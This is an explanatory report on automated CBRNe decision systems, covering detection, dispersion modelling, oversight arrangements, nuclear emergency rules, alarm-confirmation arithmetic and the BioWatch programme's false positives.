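# Audit Trails, Explanations and Human Oversight for Automated CBRNe Decision Systems

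## What automated CBRNe decision systems do

CBRNe stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, whether accidental or deliberate. An automated CBRNe decision system uses sensors, software and sometimes control equipment to detect a hazard, identify it, predict where it will spread, and recommend or carry out a protective action. A protective action is any measure that reduces people's exposure, such as shutting down a process, sheltering indoors, evacuating or taking medication.

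Much of the American equipment goes back to the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, when members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin. The gas killed 12 people in the subway that day and poisoned thousands more, according to Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Sandia National Laboratories, another US government centre, notes that the gas affected several stations in less than ten minutes. DomPrep's *Revisiting PROTECT*, a trade article on the warning system that followed, reports that the authorities needed more than 75 minutes to work out what kind of attack it was and coordinate a response.

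These systems use two kinds of software. Fixed-rule automation acts when measurements meet conditions that engineers wrote in advance, and an inspector can read and challenge those rules. Learned components get their behaviour from training on data. They often have no such rules to read, so an inspector has to judge them largely by testing.

### The decision chain

Suppose a toxic vapour starts spreading through the lower concourse of a large railway station at ten past eight on a weekday morning. Nobody knows yet whether a tank has leaked or somebody has released the vapour. The response has five steps: sensing, identification, hazard prediction, recommendation and protective action.

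Detectors in the concourse sample the air and raise an alarm when the signal meets a set condition, which is the simplest form of fixed-rule automation. According to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), many public venues with open access have some form of chemical detection. The American system PROTECT (Program for Response Options and Technology Enhancements for Chemical/Biological Terrorism) connects such detectors to closed-circuit television, dispersion modelling and response protocols (Argonne National Laboratory, 2022). When a detector raises an alarm, the cameras automatically turn to the spot so that the operator can see whether passengers are collapsing or a cleaner has spilled some solvent. An alarm caused by the solvent would be a false alarm even though the detector measured correctly, because the term covers any alarm raised without the hazard that the system is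 meant to find.

The operator now needs to know which chemical is in the air, because public advice and medical treatment depend on it. A standard laboratory method, gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, separates a sample into its components and sorts them by mass. Traditional software then applies thresholds and written rules to the result. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Conditional Generative Framework with Peak-Aware Attention for Robust Chemical Detection under Interferences*, explain that in the field, fuel, solvents, soil and building materials cause false alarms by adding misleading peaks and background noise.

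Learned components may handle such clutter better. Mathews, Lalko and colleagues (2026), in *Standoff chemical identification of harmful aerosols*, shone laser light through a chamber of suspended particles and identified the chemical from the light that returned, without taking a sample. Their software first subtracts the absorption of ordinary gases such as water vapour and checks whether anything but background remains. A neural network then gives a likelihood for each of about 100 chemicals, and a final filter rejects spectra that resemble nothing in the library. For a railway station, that filter may matter as much as the network, because without it the classifier has to assign one of those chemicals to every substance, including a cleaning fluid missing from its library.

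A dispersion model calculates how air carries and dilutes the vapour, usually from physics equations. In the United States, the Interagency Modeling and Atmospheric Assessment Center (IMAAC) coordinates these forecasts, which FEMA describes as the federal position during a release. Experts on call run the model, check the results and help officials interpret them, according to UCAR's *IMAAC Information*, an older page from a US consortium for atmospheric research. FEMA (2020) gives 30 minutes from activation as the target for a first forecast. FEMA's *Interagency Modeling and Atmospheric Assessment Center (IMAAC)* (2023) describes an incident in which the centre issued nine updates in six days as threats and weather changed, and also checked the evacuation zone.

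Thirty minutes is a long time in a crowded concourse, so for PROTECT, Argonne's engineers did part of the work beforehand by releasing a harmless gas in several subway systems, tracking it, and building the results into the software. Researchers are also trying to make the calculation faster. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Real-Time Gas Emission Inversion* (2025) describes solving the equations of airflow and gas transport offline, then training a small neural network to reproduce the link between a gas source and the sensor readings it would cause. The network replaces the slow simulation when someone needs to trace readings back to their source. *Intrusive and Non-Intrusive Model Order Reduction for Airborne Contaminant Transport* (2026) uses simplified models for the same purpose and maps the probability that the concentration at each place exceeds a given level. It also cites work in which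 wrong wind directions put the predicted plume in the wrong place, an error that a faster model does not correct.

PROTECT then shows the station operator a list of options, which includes stopping the trains, opening or closing ventilation shafts and ordering an evacuation. DomPrep says the recommendations are based on a set of conditions, and Argonne says they are based on response protocols, so judging by these public accounts, this step is also fixed-rule automation. Kegyes, Süle and Abonyi (2024), in *Machine learning -based decision support framework for CBRN protection*, review more ambitious systems that rank standing procedures by their relevance to the incident and calculate the probability of each outcome. HSToday's *Beyond the Fog*, a practitioner's paper, argues that AI plume models would help leaders choose a course of action. It cites the 2005 refinery explosion in Texas City,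 where responders had no accurate real-time model of the chemical cloud. This example is a reason to try the technology, but it doesn't show that a model would have helped.

People carry out most of the last step. Station staff stop the trains and clear the concourse, and when the fire service arrives it can connect to PROTECT for current data. Authority over the response may change at this point. Fire and rescue services generally lead the response to a CBRN incident that occurs without warning, but the police may take over if it qualifies as a terrorist attack. NATO's *Non-Binding Guidelines for Enhanced Civil-Military Cooperation* warn of tension between responders and investigators when nobody has settled their roles. A rule that "the operator" must approve an action therefore has to specify who holds that authority at each stage of the incident.

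In an early exercise in a US subway, PROTECT cut the total response time to five minutes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Subway emergency response time slashed* gives the previous time as 35 minutes, while DomPrep gives an estimated 31. Both sources have an interest in the system, since Argonne is a developer and the DomPrep account comes from the licensee's marketing director. The exercise used smoke in place of the toxic material. The result is good evidence that linked sensors and communications speed up coordination, but such an exercise cannot show how operators treat an alarm they half expect to be false.

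### What sets these decisions apart

Real CBRNe events are rare. Kegyes and colleagues point out that they happen in such different places and circumstances that analysts can hardly classify or compare them. Rarity also distorts what operators learn from experience. With invented figures of one real release in twenty years and one false alarm a month, the station's staff would see 240 false alarms and one true alarm over that period. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.6 per cent of the time but would miss the only real release.

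For learned components, the shortage starts earlier, with the training data. Yoon and colleagues note that real measurements are expensive and slow, and that safety and security rules often limit them. They measured substitute chemicals and generated more data with a generative network, a program that produces new examples resembling its training data. Mathews and colleagues trained their system on spectra from optical calculations and tested it on benzyl fentanyl, a stand-in for the opioid fentanyl. *Deep learning recognition and analysis of Volatile Organic Compounds* (2025) reports that synthetic spectra trained its networks as effectively as measured ones.

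That last result is encouraging, but the generative network had learned from the same laboratory measurements, so it cannot be relied on to supply an interfering substance that those measurements lacked. A detector built this way can be two steps removed from the real hazard, because the synthetic data imitate measurements of a substitute, which itself imitates the agent. Field tests only partly solve this problem. MIT (2025) reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, tested 16 sensors in the New York subway amid ordinary traffic and dust, but the team released a harmless aerosol rather than a real agent.

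Responding late and responding to a false alarm can both do harm. Every minute of delay exposes more people, but Trina Vian, who led the New York project, said that people can get hurt in a mass evacuation and that false alarms erode trust in the system and the authorities behind it. According to NATO's guidelines, an unseen hazard may also produce a disproportionate number of psychological casualties. Evacuating whenever there is doubt is therefore not a safe default. Vian's team looked for "low-regret" responses, which have little operational consequence if the alarm proves false. It tested air curtains, filters and a fine water spray that pulls particles out of the air. These measures are natural candidates for automation because a machine can start them early with little disruption.

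### Who can stop the machine

Oversight arrangements differ in what happens when the person in charge does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, so an inattentive operator delays action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own and a supervisor can stop or override it, so an inattentive supervisor lets the system's mistakes continue. In fully automatic operation, the system acts without approval and nobody is in a position to intervene, as when a nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down.

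Designers make this choice separately for each action, so one installation can mix all three. PROTECT's cameras turn automatically, but its operator decides whether to stop the trains. A designer could also let the software close the ventilation shafts immediately and give the operator a button to reopen them.

A single robot can combine several levels of human oversight. *UGV-CBRN* (Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues, 2024) describes a tracked reconnaissance vehicle built to support the Austrian Armed Forces in disaster response. The vehicle explores a site and maps its layout and radiation autonomously, while an operator watches and can override the driving with any manual command, which puts the human on the loop. To sample a suspicious powder, the operator triggers each movement of the arm in turn and corrects its position by camera. To close a valve, the operator positions, closes and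 turns the gripper manually, because valves and their surroundings vary too much for a set routine. If the vehicle loses contact with the operator, it automatically drives back to its starting point. Schwaiger and colleagues do not use the three oversight terms. Their criterion is that tasks carrying considerable responsibility stay with a person.

Trials of the robot with real radioactive sources at a decommissioned nuclear power plant and a disaster training ground demonstrated the division of labour more convincingly than the hardware. The prototype gripper's materials were too weak to turn a valve, and bright outdoor light broke up the map.

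Automated systems can also help investigators who arrive after an incident. In *A Virtual Environment with Multi-Robot Navigation, Analytics, and Decision Support*, Smyth, Fennell and colleagues (2018) note that nobody investigates such scenes routinely. They modelled a train carrying radioactive material in open country. On the operator's command, simulated drones divide up the area and photograph it, and a neural network marks objects of interest in the pictures. A probabilistic model estimates whether the threat is chemical, biological or radiological, and a search tool ranks the relevant procedures, reordering them as reports come in. The investigator makes the decisions about the scene, but the ranking influences which procedure they read first. The network was trained on pictures from the same virtual scene, so the demonstration does not show how well it would perform on a real one.

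### Audit trail, transparency and explanation

People who call for "accountable" systems often run together three things that serve different readers at different times.

| Term | Question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail: a protected, time-ordered record from which a decision can be reconstructed | What happened, in what order, and who or what caused it? | Investigators, inspectors and courts, afterwards |
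| Transparency: information about a system's purpose, limits and performance | What is the system for, and where does it fail? | Operators, inspectors and the public, before anyone relies on it |
| Explanation: an account of why the system produced one particular output | Why this alarm, or this advice, now? | The operator during the incident, and reviewers later |

The manager who buys the station's detector wants to know which chemicals its library covers. This is a matter of transparency, and the European Union's AI Act imposes transparency duties. At ten past eight, the operator wants to know why the screen shows one chemical and not another. A week later, an investigator wants the readings, the software version and the name of the person who approved the evacuation.

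A system can have an audit trail, explanations or human oversight without having the others. For one measurement, the network of Mathews and colleagues gave benzyl fentanyl a probability above 0.99. A log can record that number without showing which part of the spectrum produced it. Their plot of the measured curve against the curve for the named chemical comes closer to an explanation, because a chemist can compare the two and disagree with the result. Kegyes and colleagues consider such checks necessary because, they argue, CBRN protection is too critical to delegate fully to machines and people cannot easily draw understandable relations from a black-box model.

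### What is in service in 2026

The systems that protect the public today rely mainly on fixed rules, physical models and people. PROTECT runs in several large US subway systems, with a combined annual ridership above 200 million according to an undated DomPrep count. There is no full public list of these systems because the operators keep the cities secret for security reasons. New York's transit authority expected to finish extending its installation in 2026. IMAAC supplies forecasts for real releases. If machine learning is in operational use anywhere, it is in hazard prediction. Kegyes and colleagues report that several automated packages for modelling contamination are in live use and that machine learning handles some of their subtasks, but they give no details.

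The newer identification methods, the fast substitutes for airflow simulation, the reconnaissance robot and the investigation tools are research projects or prototypes. Biological detection is also unsettled. The United States has long run BioWatch, a programme of air samplers, but in September 2026 Department of Homeland Security officials were still rethinking how to detect biological agents, as Graham (2026) reported in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*.

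Language models are at an earlier stage in the control rooms where officials coordinate a response. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a study for the same department, treats them as a technology that emergency managers still need to prepare for. It identifies invented answers as a barrier to high-stakes use and finds gaps in the disaster data that the models would learn from. Another difficulty is that much of the information in a control room during an incident exists only in paper notes or conversation, so it is unavailable to both models and audit trails.

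## Which actions a machine may take alone

Nuclear power plants use both full automation and human approval on one site. When measurements in the core leave their permitted range, equipment shuts the reactor down without anyone's approval. If the same accident threatens people outside the plant, a named person has to classify the emergency and approve any recommendation to evacuate, and a public official then decides whether to follow it. The hazard is the same in both cases, so other factors must explain the difference, mainly the time available, the consequences of a mistake and who bears them.

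### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor's protection system is fixed-rule automation. Several separate sets of sensors measure quantities such as coolant pressure, temperature and the rate of the chain reaction. Each set compares its readings with limits that engineers chose in advance. When enough sets agree that a limit has been passed, commonly two out of four, the system cuts the current that holds up the control rods. In a pressurised-water reactor, the rods then fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Because of the voting, one broken sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a shutdown. A power failure also releases the rods, so a common equipment fault leads to the safe state.

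Regulators also limit how soon a safety analysis may rely on a person, which engineers call crediting an operator action. In the first minutes of an accident, the crew faces many alarms at once and has to work out what has failed. The UK regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) therefore call for safety systems to start automatically in fast faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements, SSR-2/1 (2016), call for enough automation that operators need not act within a "justified" period. They set no figure for this period, so the designer must justify its length. American reviewers compare the time available with the time crews need, and look for a margin. Operators may act sooner under any of these rules, but the safety analysis must not rely on their doing so.

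The crew can also start a shutdown. IEEE 603 (2018), an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, requires controls in the control room that let operators start the automatic protective actions by hand, using as little equipment as possible. Once an action has begun, it runs to completion, and returning the system to normal takes a deliberate step. The IAEA also requires designs that prevent operators from defeating the protection system but do not obstruct correct action. A person can therefore start a shutdown when the machine fails to, but cannot easily cancel one that the machine has started. In an ordinary human-on-the-loop arrangement, by contrast, the supervisor's main power is to stop the machine.

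This asymmetry makes sense because a needless shutdown leaves the reactor in a safe state and mainly means lost electricity, though it does carry some safety risk. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then has more needless trips, which shut down the reactor and make the safety systems operate more often than they should.

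### Classifying an emergency and advising the public

American nuclear plants classify emergencies using emergency action levels, which the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) defines as observable thresholds set in advance for each site. The most serious class, a general emergency, covers actual or imminent melting of the core with a possible loss of containment, as well as attacks that take the plant out of its operator's control.

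A computer could apply many of these thresholds, but American plans leave approval of the emergency class to a person. The NRC and FEMA judge the plans against *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019). In the consultation draft, they assigned the approval to the operations shift manager until an emergency coordinator or director takes over. An adviser evaluates the state of the plant and recommends a class.

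Holtec Decommissioning International's *License Amendment Request to Revise the Palisades Nuclear Plant Site Emergency Plan* (2024), written for the restart of a plant in Michigan, calls for staff to classify an emergency as soon as they can recognise the conditions, and always within 15 minutes. Under the same request, a declaration may be unnecessary if operators are already bringing the plant back within limits. Federal rules require the plant to be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

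In a general emergency, a nuclear plant only recommends protective action. An official such as the state governor or the incident commander makes the decision, as the NRC explains in *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), its response to a petition for new rules. One commenter on the petition said current guidance gives the authorities a further 15 minutes to decide.

These three steps can take up to 45 minutes. The notification rule goes back to a 1975 study in which a release could begin 30 minutes after the start of the accident. Under that assumption, people could meet every deadline and still reach a decision after the release had begun. The NRC now says that newer accident studies and reactor designs would probably not support the 30-minute assumption and suggest there would be more time before a release. Leaving the decision with people is easier to defend if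 accidents develop more slowly than planners once assumed.

The duty to approve is also hard to delegate. The 1980 edition of the *Criteria*, which the NRC still lists beside the 2019 one, bars the coordinator from delegating certain duties to others in the emergency organisation, including the decision to notify the authorities and recommend protective actions. A successor can take over the whole post, as when a director relieves the shift manager, but a coordinator who keeps the post must also keep the decision. The rule was written with colleagues in mind, but if the coordinator may not leave the decision to a trained colleague, it is difficult to see how they could leave it to software.

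Software does much of the work before the decision. At Palisades, a program estimates radiation doses at various distances up to ten miles from near-real-time inputs, and staff have a manual method if it fails. Flowcharts then turn plant conditions, wind direction and dose estimates into a recommendation. These steps are nearly as mechanical as those of a reactor shutdown, and the approval exists for cases the flowchart does not fit.

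In 2011 NRC and FEMA added a supplement on protective action strategies to the earlier edition of the *Criteria*, drawing on a study that compared strategies across a range of core-melt accidents. The study found that sheltering indoors protected people better than evacuation when a severe accident developed quickly at a site with long evacuation times. In many other scenarios, evacuating the people nearest the plant first worked better than evacuating everyone at once. The best choice depends on road conditions, the weather and whether traffic control is in place, which local officials know better than the plant's staff. The supplement does not change the authority of state, tribal and local bodies.

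Inspectors give special weight to classification, public notification, dose assessment and off-site protective action, which the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) names as the core risk-significant standards. Protective action for workers on the site is not one of them. The rules may become looser. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would remove prescriptive wording that the agency considers less important to safety and make performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types.

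### Toxic gas in process plants

Chemical plants divide the work similarly. Where a leak of chlorine or hydrogen sulphide could kill within minutes, gas detectors can feed a safety controller that is separate from the one running the process. For example, when two out of three detectors read above a set level, the controller closes isolation valves, stops pumps and shuts the air intakes of the control building. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, grades each safety function by how reliably it has to work. A mistaken shutdown interrupts production, and restarting carries some risk. The site's emergency staff and the public authorities remain responsible for warning or moving the neighbours.

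Letting a machine act alone is of little use if the equipment it controls fails. In August 2002, a hose burst while workers were unloading chlorine from a railcar in Festus, Missouri. The US Chemical Safety Board found that corrosion had kept the emergency shutdown valves from closing properly. About 48,000 pounds (22 tonnes) of chlorine escaped over nearly three hours. Testing only the controller would miss this kind of failure, so tests have to move the valves too.

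### When to act before confirmation

A designer can decide which actions to automate by comparing two possible mistakes, waiting when a hazard is real and acting when it is not. Suppose an alarm has sounded and a check lasting a few minutes would settle whether the hazard is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, H the harm avoided by acting now instead of after the check, and C the loss from acting when there is no hazard.

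Waiting loses H if the hazard is real, so its expected loss is pH. Acting at once loses C if there is no hazard, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Acting at once is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + H)

H measures only the harm caused by the delay. A very dangerous release can have a small H if it moves slowly, because waiting for the check adds little harm. In that case the threshold is close to 1 and the system should wait.

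The figures below are invented for the railway station with the toxic vapour. One unit is a harm as bad as one serious injury.

| Action | C | H | Act now if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the air ducts between concourse and platforms | 0.05 | 20 | 0.25% |
| Evacuate the surrounding district | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Evacuate the district, fast-moving plume | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Evacuate the district, slow leak | 30 | 2 | 94% |

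The station in the earlier example had 240 false alarms and one true one in twenty years, so the probability that a single alarm is real is 1 in 241, or about 0.4 per cent. That is enough to close the ducts but far too low to evacuate the district, even with a fast plume. Over the twenty years, needless closures would cause a loss of 12 units, and the one timely closure would prevent a loss of 20. Evacuating on the same evidence would cause a loss of 7,200 units from false alarms. A second detector, a camera or a person has to raise the probability a great deal before anyone evacuates the district.

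H also has to be a net figure. Closing the ducts keeps vapour away from the platforms but may trap it among the people in the concourse. If the trapped vapour would do more harm than the closure prevents, H is negative and closing the ducts is unjustified, however likely a release is. An action that looks harmless in a false alarm can still be wrong in a real release, so engineers should test it in both cases.

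The US Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides for radiation emergencies state the projected dose at which officials should consider a particular action. The agency set those doses by weighing the health risk from radiation against the costs and risks of the action. Much of the argument about values therefore takes place years before an accident, and the officials on duty start from a set dose. The agency still expects them to weigh the risks of the action at the time.

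### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows p well for a rare event. A detector network that has never been exposed to a real attack has no record of attacks from which to estimate p. A neural network's score cannot replace p. For example, the score from Mathews and colleagues' classifier only compares a chemical with others in a library, and does not account for how rarely anyone releases that chemical.

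The rule can still work when p is known only as a range. Suppose experts put p between 0.1 and 5 per cent. They can all agree not to evacuate, because the whole range is below the 60 per cent threshold for evacuation. The threshold for closing the ducts, 0.25 per cent, falls inside the range, so the formula gives no single answer, but the sizes of the possible mistakes can be compared. If p is 0.1 per cent, closing the ducts is worse than waiting by about 0.03 units on average. If p is 5 per cent, waiting is worse by about 0.95 units. Closing them is therefore the better choice unless there are good reasons to trust the low figure.

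Disagreement about C is harder to resolve because it concerns which harms to count. In a petition that the NRC answered in 2025, Thomas McKenna asked for rules to ensure that protective actions do more good than harm. He argued that moving people out during a general emergency may kill more of them, especially the elderly, than the radiation would. The 2011 supplement describes evacuation as effective and injuries to the public as rare. Both claims can be true, because the supplement refers to injuries during the evacuation, while McKenna also counts harm to people who then have to live somewhere else. If his wider count raised C for the district from 30 to 180, the threshold would rise from 60 to 90 per cent.

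Other commenters opposed McKenna. One wanted evacuation planning expanded and thought the petition would reduce the nuclear industry's liability, a claim the NRC denied. The NRC agreed to consider the petition in its rulemaking and also took up McKenna's point about worst-case dose estimates. The protective action guides already include a safety margin, so a planner who applies them to an exaggerated dose estimate adds a second, unintended margin. The NRC expects realistic estimates to lead to fewer needless evacuations.

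The formula also treats losses as additive, so it scores a one per cent chance of a thousand deaths the same as the certainty of ten, although many officials would not treat them alike. Reversibility matters too. An operator can reopen the ducts within a minute, but nobody can undo the transfer of an intensive-care patient, and evacuees stuck in traffic can no longer shelter at home. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to begin with measures that leave other options open, such as the air curtains and filters that the MIT team tried in the New York subway. It is not a general reason to wait, because delay may do equally irreversible harm to people who are breathing the vapour.

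### Sorting systems by consequence and autonomy

The threshold assumes that the system works as designed. The three nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) account for failure by sorting AI systems into four regions, based on how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the AI acts.

| Region | Effect of an AI failure on safety or security | Role of the AI | Consequence for oversight |
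|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | Informs or assists people | Users may have more freedom in deploying it |
| Two | Minimal or none | Acts under supervision or alone | People may have less time to step in, and the model needs upkeep |
| Three | Potentially significant | Informs or assists people | People can check the output first, and the check must be robust |
| Four | Potentially significant | Acts under supervision or alone | A check may take too long, so the AI must work or sturdier equipment must limit the damage |

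The regulators say that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that the diagram does not quantify risk. They classify a reactor protection system as automated, and call a system autonomous only if it responds to situations it was not programmed to handle. The long record of automatic reactor shutdown is therefore weak evidence for letting a learned component act alone.

The same learned component can fall into different regions depending on what it controls. A classifier that names the vapour for an operator who is considering an evacuation belongs in region three. If it starts the evacuation itself, it belongs in region four. If it only points the cameras, it is probably in region two. The turbine example shows why the region should not be decided too quickly, since a maintenance planning tool can seem harmless even though its advice could cause extra reactor shutdowns.

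For the most serious cases, the regulators suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible equipment that can prevent an unknown failure from causing harm. They say that some failures would be so grave that an operator would struggle to justify using AI at all. In the station, this could mean letting the fixed-rule detector keep its ability to close the ducts on its own. The classifier could trigger an earlier closure but could not block one, the same asymmetry as in the reactor. A classifier failure would then leave passengers no worse protected than before, though it could cause some extra false alarms.

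The diagram has no axis for delay. Moving a system from region four to region three may leave people exposed while somebody checks the output, even though the move looks safer. Elsewhere in the paper, the regulators accept that using an AI system to handle hazardous material in a sealed glove box may be worth a small risk of damage to the box, because it spares workers a radiation dose. The same reasoning applies to minutes saved in an emergency, so a designer needs the threshold as well as the diagram.

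### Moral trade-offs when time is short

SAPEA, a body through which Europe's science academies advise the European Commission, takes a stricter position. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025) argues that people should not refer morally difficult decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool. SAPEA accepts AI for sensing, analysing information and estimating risk, but is wary of using it to move from analysis to decision. It argues that the values at stake are often too abstract to formalise, and that a machine cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them. It also doubts that AI has any mandate for such weighty decisions, and adds that AI copes poorly with local circumstances and with crises for which no training data exist.

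The station's ducts are a difficult case for this view. Closing them may protect hundreds of people on the platforms but leave those in the concourse worse off, which is a moral trade-off. In Tokyo the gas had spread through several stations long before the authorities understood the attack. If the ducts had to stay open until an official had weighed the two groups against each other, the people on the platforms would be exposed to the gas for longer.

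SAPEA's reasons, however, concern who makes the choice, and people can make it before the incident. The transport authority can decide, after a public debate if it wishes, when protecting the platforms takes priority, and engineers can then write that decision into a rule. At ten past eight the machine carries out a choice that accountable people have already made, much as a reactor protection system does. If a learned component estimated C and H for itself during the incident, it would be making the trade-off, and SAPEA's objection would apply in full.

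Choosing in advance works less well for evacuation. The harm and disruption caused by moving a district depend on the hour, the weather and whether the hospital has enough ambulances that day, and no table written years earlier will cover all of this. Most of that burden also falls on the public, whereas a mistaken reactor shutdown mainly costs the company that runs the plant. There is a good case for keeping the evacuation decision with an official who can answer for it. Planners can still shorten the wait by preparing the recommendation in advance, as in the flowcharts at Palisades, so that the person on duty only has to look for reasons to depart from it.

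SAPEA found no evidence so far on the right level of human control for different uses in crisis management, so its position on moral decisions rests on argument rather than experiment. It also reads Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk tasks, an interpretation that depends on the wording of the Act. Its account of human approval requires that the person be able to understand and question the advice. If the operator can only press "accept", waiting for them delays the decision and adds little protection.

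Unforeseen cases are the hardest. For example, an unfamiliar agent may threaten two neighbourhoods that share one road out, with only minutes to act and no agreement on which to evacuate first. Neither the learned component's training data nor the official's plans cover the situation. The case for SAPEA's rule is strongest here, because the choice between the neighbourhoods depends on estimates of p and H, and the machine's estimates are least reliable in such situations. The system can still immediately start automatic measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as closing air intakes in both neighbourhoods, while an official decides who leaves first.

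## How detector alarms are confirmed before people act

A single alarm rarely justifies an evacuation, so officials look for more evidence first. The value of that evidence depends on how rare the hazard is and whether the second check can fail for the same reason as the detector.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hazard is real once an alarm has sounded. Let r be the share of all tests in which the hazard is present, s the probability of an alarm when it is present, and f the probability of an alarm when it is absent. The probability p that an alarm is real is then:

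p = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

This is the p that a designer compares with the threshold for acting before confirmation.

A network of 600 air samplers, each producing one filter a day, would give a laboratory 4.38 million filters to test in twenty years. In this example, one of them carries a biological agent from an attack. The test detects the agent 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm on one clean filter in 100,000 (both rates are invented). On average, there would be about 44 false alarms and 0.95 true ones over the twenty years. Even with a test this accurate, the probability that any given alarm is real is about 2 per cent, because almost all the filters are clean.

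Now suppose the laboratory rechecks every positive filter with a cruder method, which also finds the agent 95 per cent of the time but gives a false alarm on one clean filter in 100. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the second leaves 0.44 false alarms and 0.90 true ones, and p rises to 67 per cent. But if a harmless soil bacterium caused the false alarms and sets off the second method too, all 44 false alarms remain and p stays at 2 per cent.

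A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a real release by the ratio of how often it appears in real releases to how often it appears in false alarms. For the cruder method, this ratio is 95 if its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, and about 1 if the same bacterium causes false positives in both.

### From air filter to local decision

The US programme BioWatch has tested city air for biological agents since 2003. Letters containing anthrax had infected 22 people and killed five in 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) installed the first collectors within 80 days of the President's announcement. The fullest public account of BioWatch's performance is *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. At that time BioWatch had about 600 collectors in more than 30 metropolitan areas,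 most of them outdoors.

A collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours, and a technician then takes the filter to a public health laboratory. The trip may take four hours and the laboratory work another eight. A result therefore arrives 12 to 36 hours after the filter catches an agent, depending largely on how early in the sampling period the agent was caught.

The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen segments of DNA until there is enough to measure. To screen, staff run one test for each agent on the programme's list. If a test reacts, they verify the result with several more tests for other segments of the same agent's DNA. If these also react, the laboratory can declare a "BioWatch Actionable Result", though officials may still decide not to act on it.

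Before the declaration, the laboratory director or a deputy reviews the data. Smole (2014) describes this review in *The BioWatch Program*, drawing on experience as a laboratory director in the Massachusetts health department. The director looks for signs that one sample has contaminated another or that a reagent has failed, and can ask specialists at DHS or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for a second opinion. The director then signs off on the result and takes professional responsibility for its reliability.

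The declaration starts notifications, including one to the local coordinator of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and a conference call should follow within two hours. On the call, local health officials, emergency responders and others hear which organism the laboratory found, how many collectors were positive and what the weather had been. They add any intelligence about threats and reports of sick people or animals. A national call with the federal agencies comes next. The officials can also ask for a model of where the material came from and where it went, but that takes six to eight hours.

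The decision is local. David Persse, who chaired Houston's BioWatch committee, described his role at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Public Health's Perspective on the Role of BioWatch in the Decision-Making Process* (2014). He had an hour to gather information before the local call, took advice during it, and then decided alone whether the result meant a threat to public health. "This is not a group decision or a democracy," he said. He also weighed the season, the wind and the collector's history, because some of Houston's collectors react more often than others to an organism that occurs naturally in the area.

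PCR detects DNA, which dead organisms also contain. To learn whether any organisms at the site are alive and able to infect people, staff have to collect new samples and culture them, which Smole says can add 24 to 72 hours. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011) reports that some officials said they would probably not hand out medication on an actionable result alone and would wait until patients fell ill. Waiting gives up most of the time the programme is meant to gain, although an early result could still prompt hospitals to look for the first cases.

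### Were the 149 results false positives?

From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 actionable results. Investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. If 600 collectors had each produced one filter a day for those twelve years, there would have been about 2.6 million filters, or very roughly one actionable result for every 18,000. The real rate of actionable results was probably somewhat higher, because the network was smaller at first.

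DHS did not regard these results as false positives, because the tests had found the DNA they were meant to find. Smole agrees that they were "true positives" from the laboratory's point of view, but adds that officials had to interpret them alongside other information. The 2011 National Academies committee called them false positives in operational terms, because no attack had caused them. CDC officials also used the term, according to GAO.

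Both sides accept the laboratory findings but disagree about what the test should show. For an official deciding whether to close a station, all 149 results were false alarms, but DHS's position fits some of them better than others. It fits better in the cases where the laboratories had found a listed agent living naturally in the environment, which DHS later dropped from the list because CDC had moved it to a lower threat category. Most of the 149, however, came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, an infection that people can catch from animals. GAO reports that experts traced these to a related bacterium that does not cause disease, so the filters held matching DNA without the dangerous bacterium.

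The argument matters because the two views suggest different remedies. If the laboratories had been making mistakes, stricter laboratory practice would have helped, and BioWatch already has a good deal of that. The National Academies' *Assessment of Current Performance* (2018) describes a quality programme in full operation since 2011. Laboratories test prepared filters alongside the real ones, daily where possible. They take a proficiency test three times a year, and auditors visit at least every other year. The prepared filters carry a genetic tag so that staff can recognise the material if it contaminates a real sample. These checks can show that a laboratory measured correctly, but they can't distinguish an attack from a bacterium that lives in the soil.

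Changing what the tests looked for probably did more. Until late 2011, screening and verification both used tests developed by CDC. DHS then replaced the screening tests with a set that targeted different DNA segments, and in December 2012 it added verification tests to separate the tularaemia bacterium from its harmless relatives. GAO counted no actionable results from then until the end of 2014. The changes may not have caused the drop, because the yearly numbers had varied widely before without explanation, and GAO did not test the cause. DHS had also adopted a stricter criterion for calling a test positive, which usually makes a test less sensitive. The problem is not permanently solved, because bacteria evolve and new relatives keep appearing.

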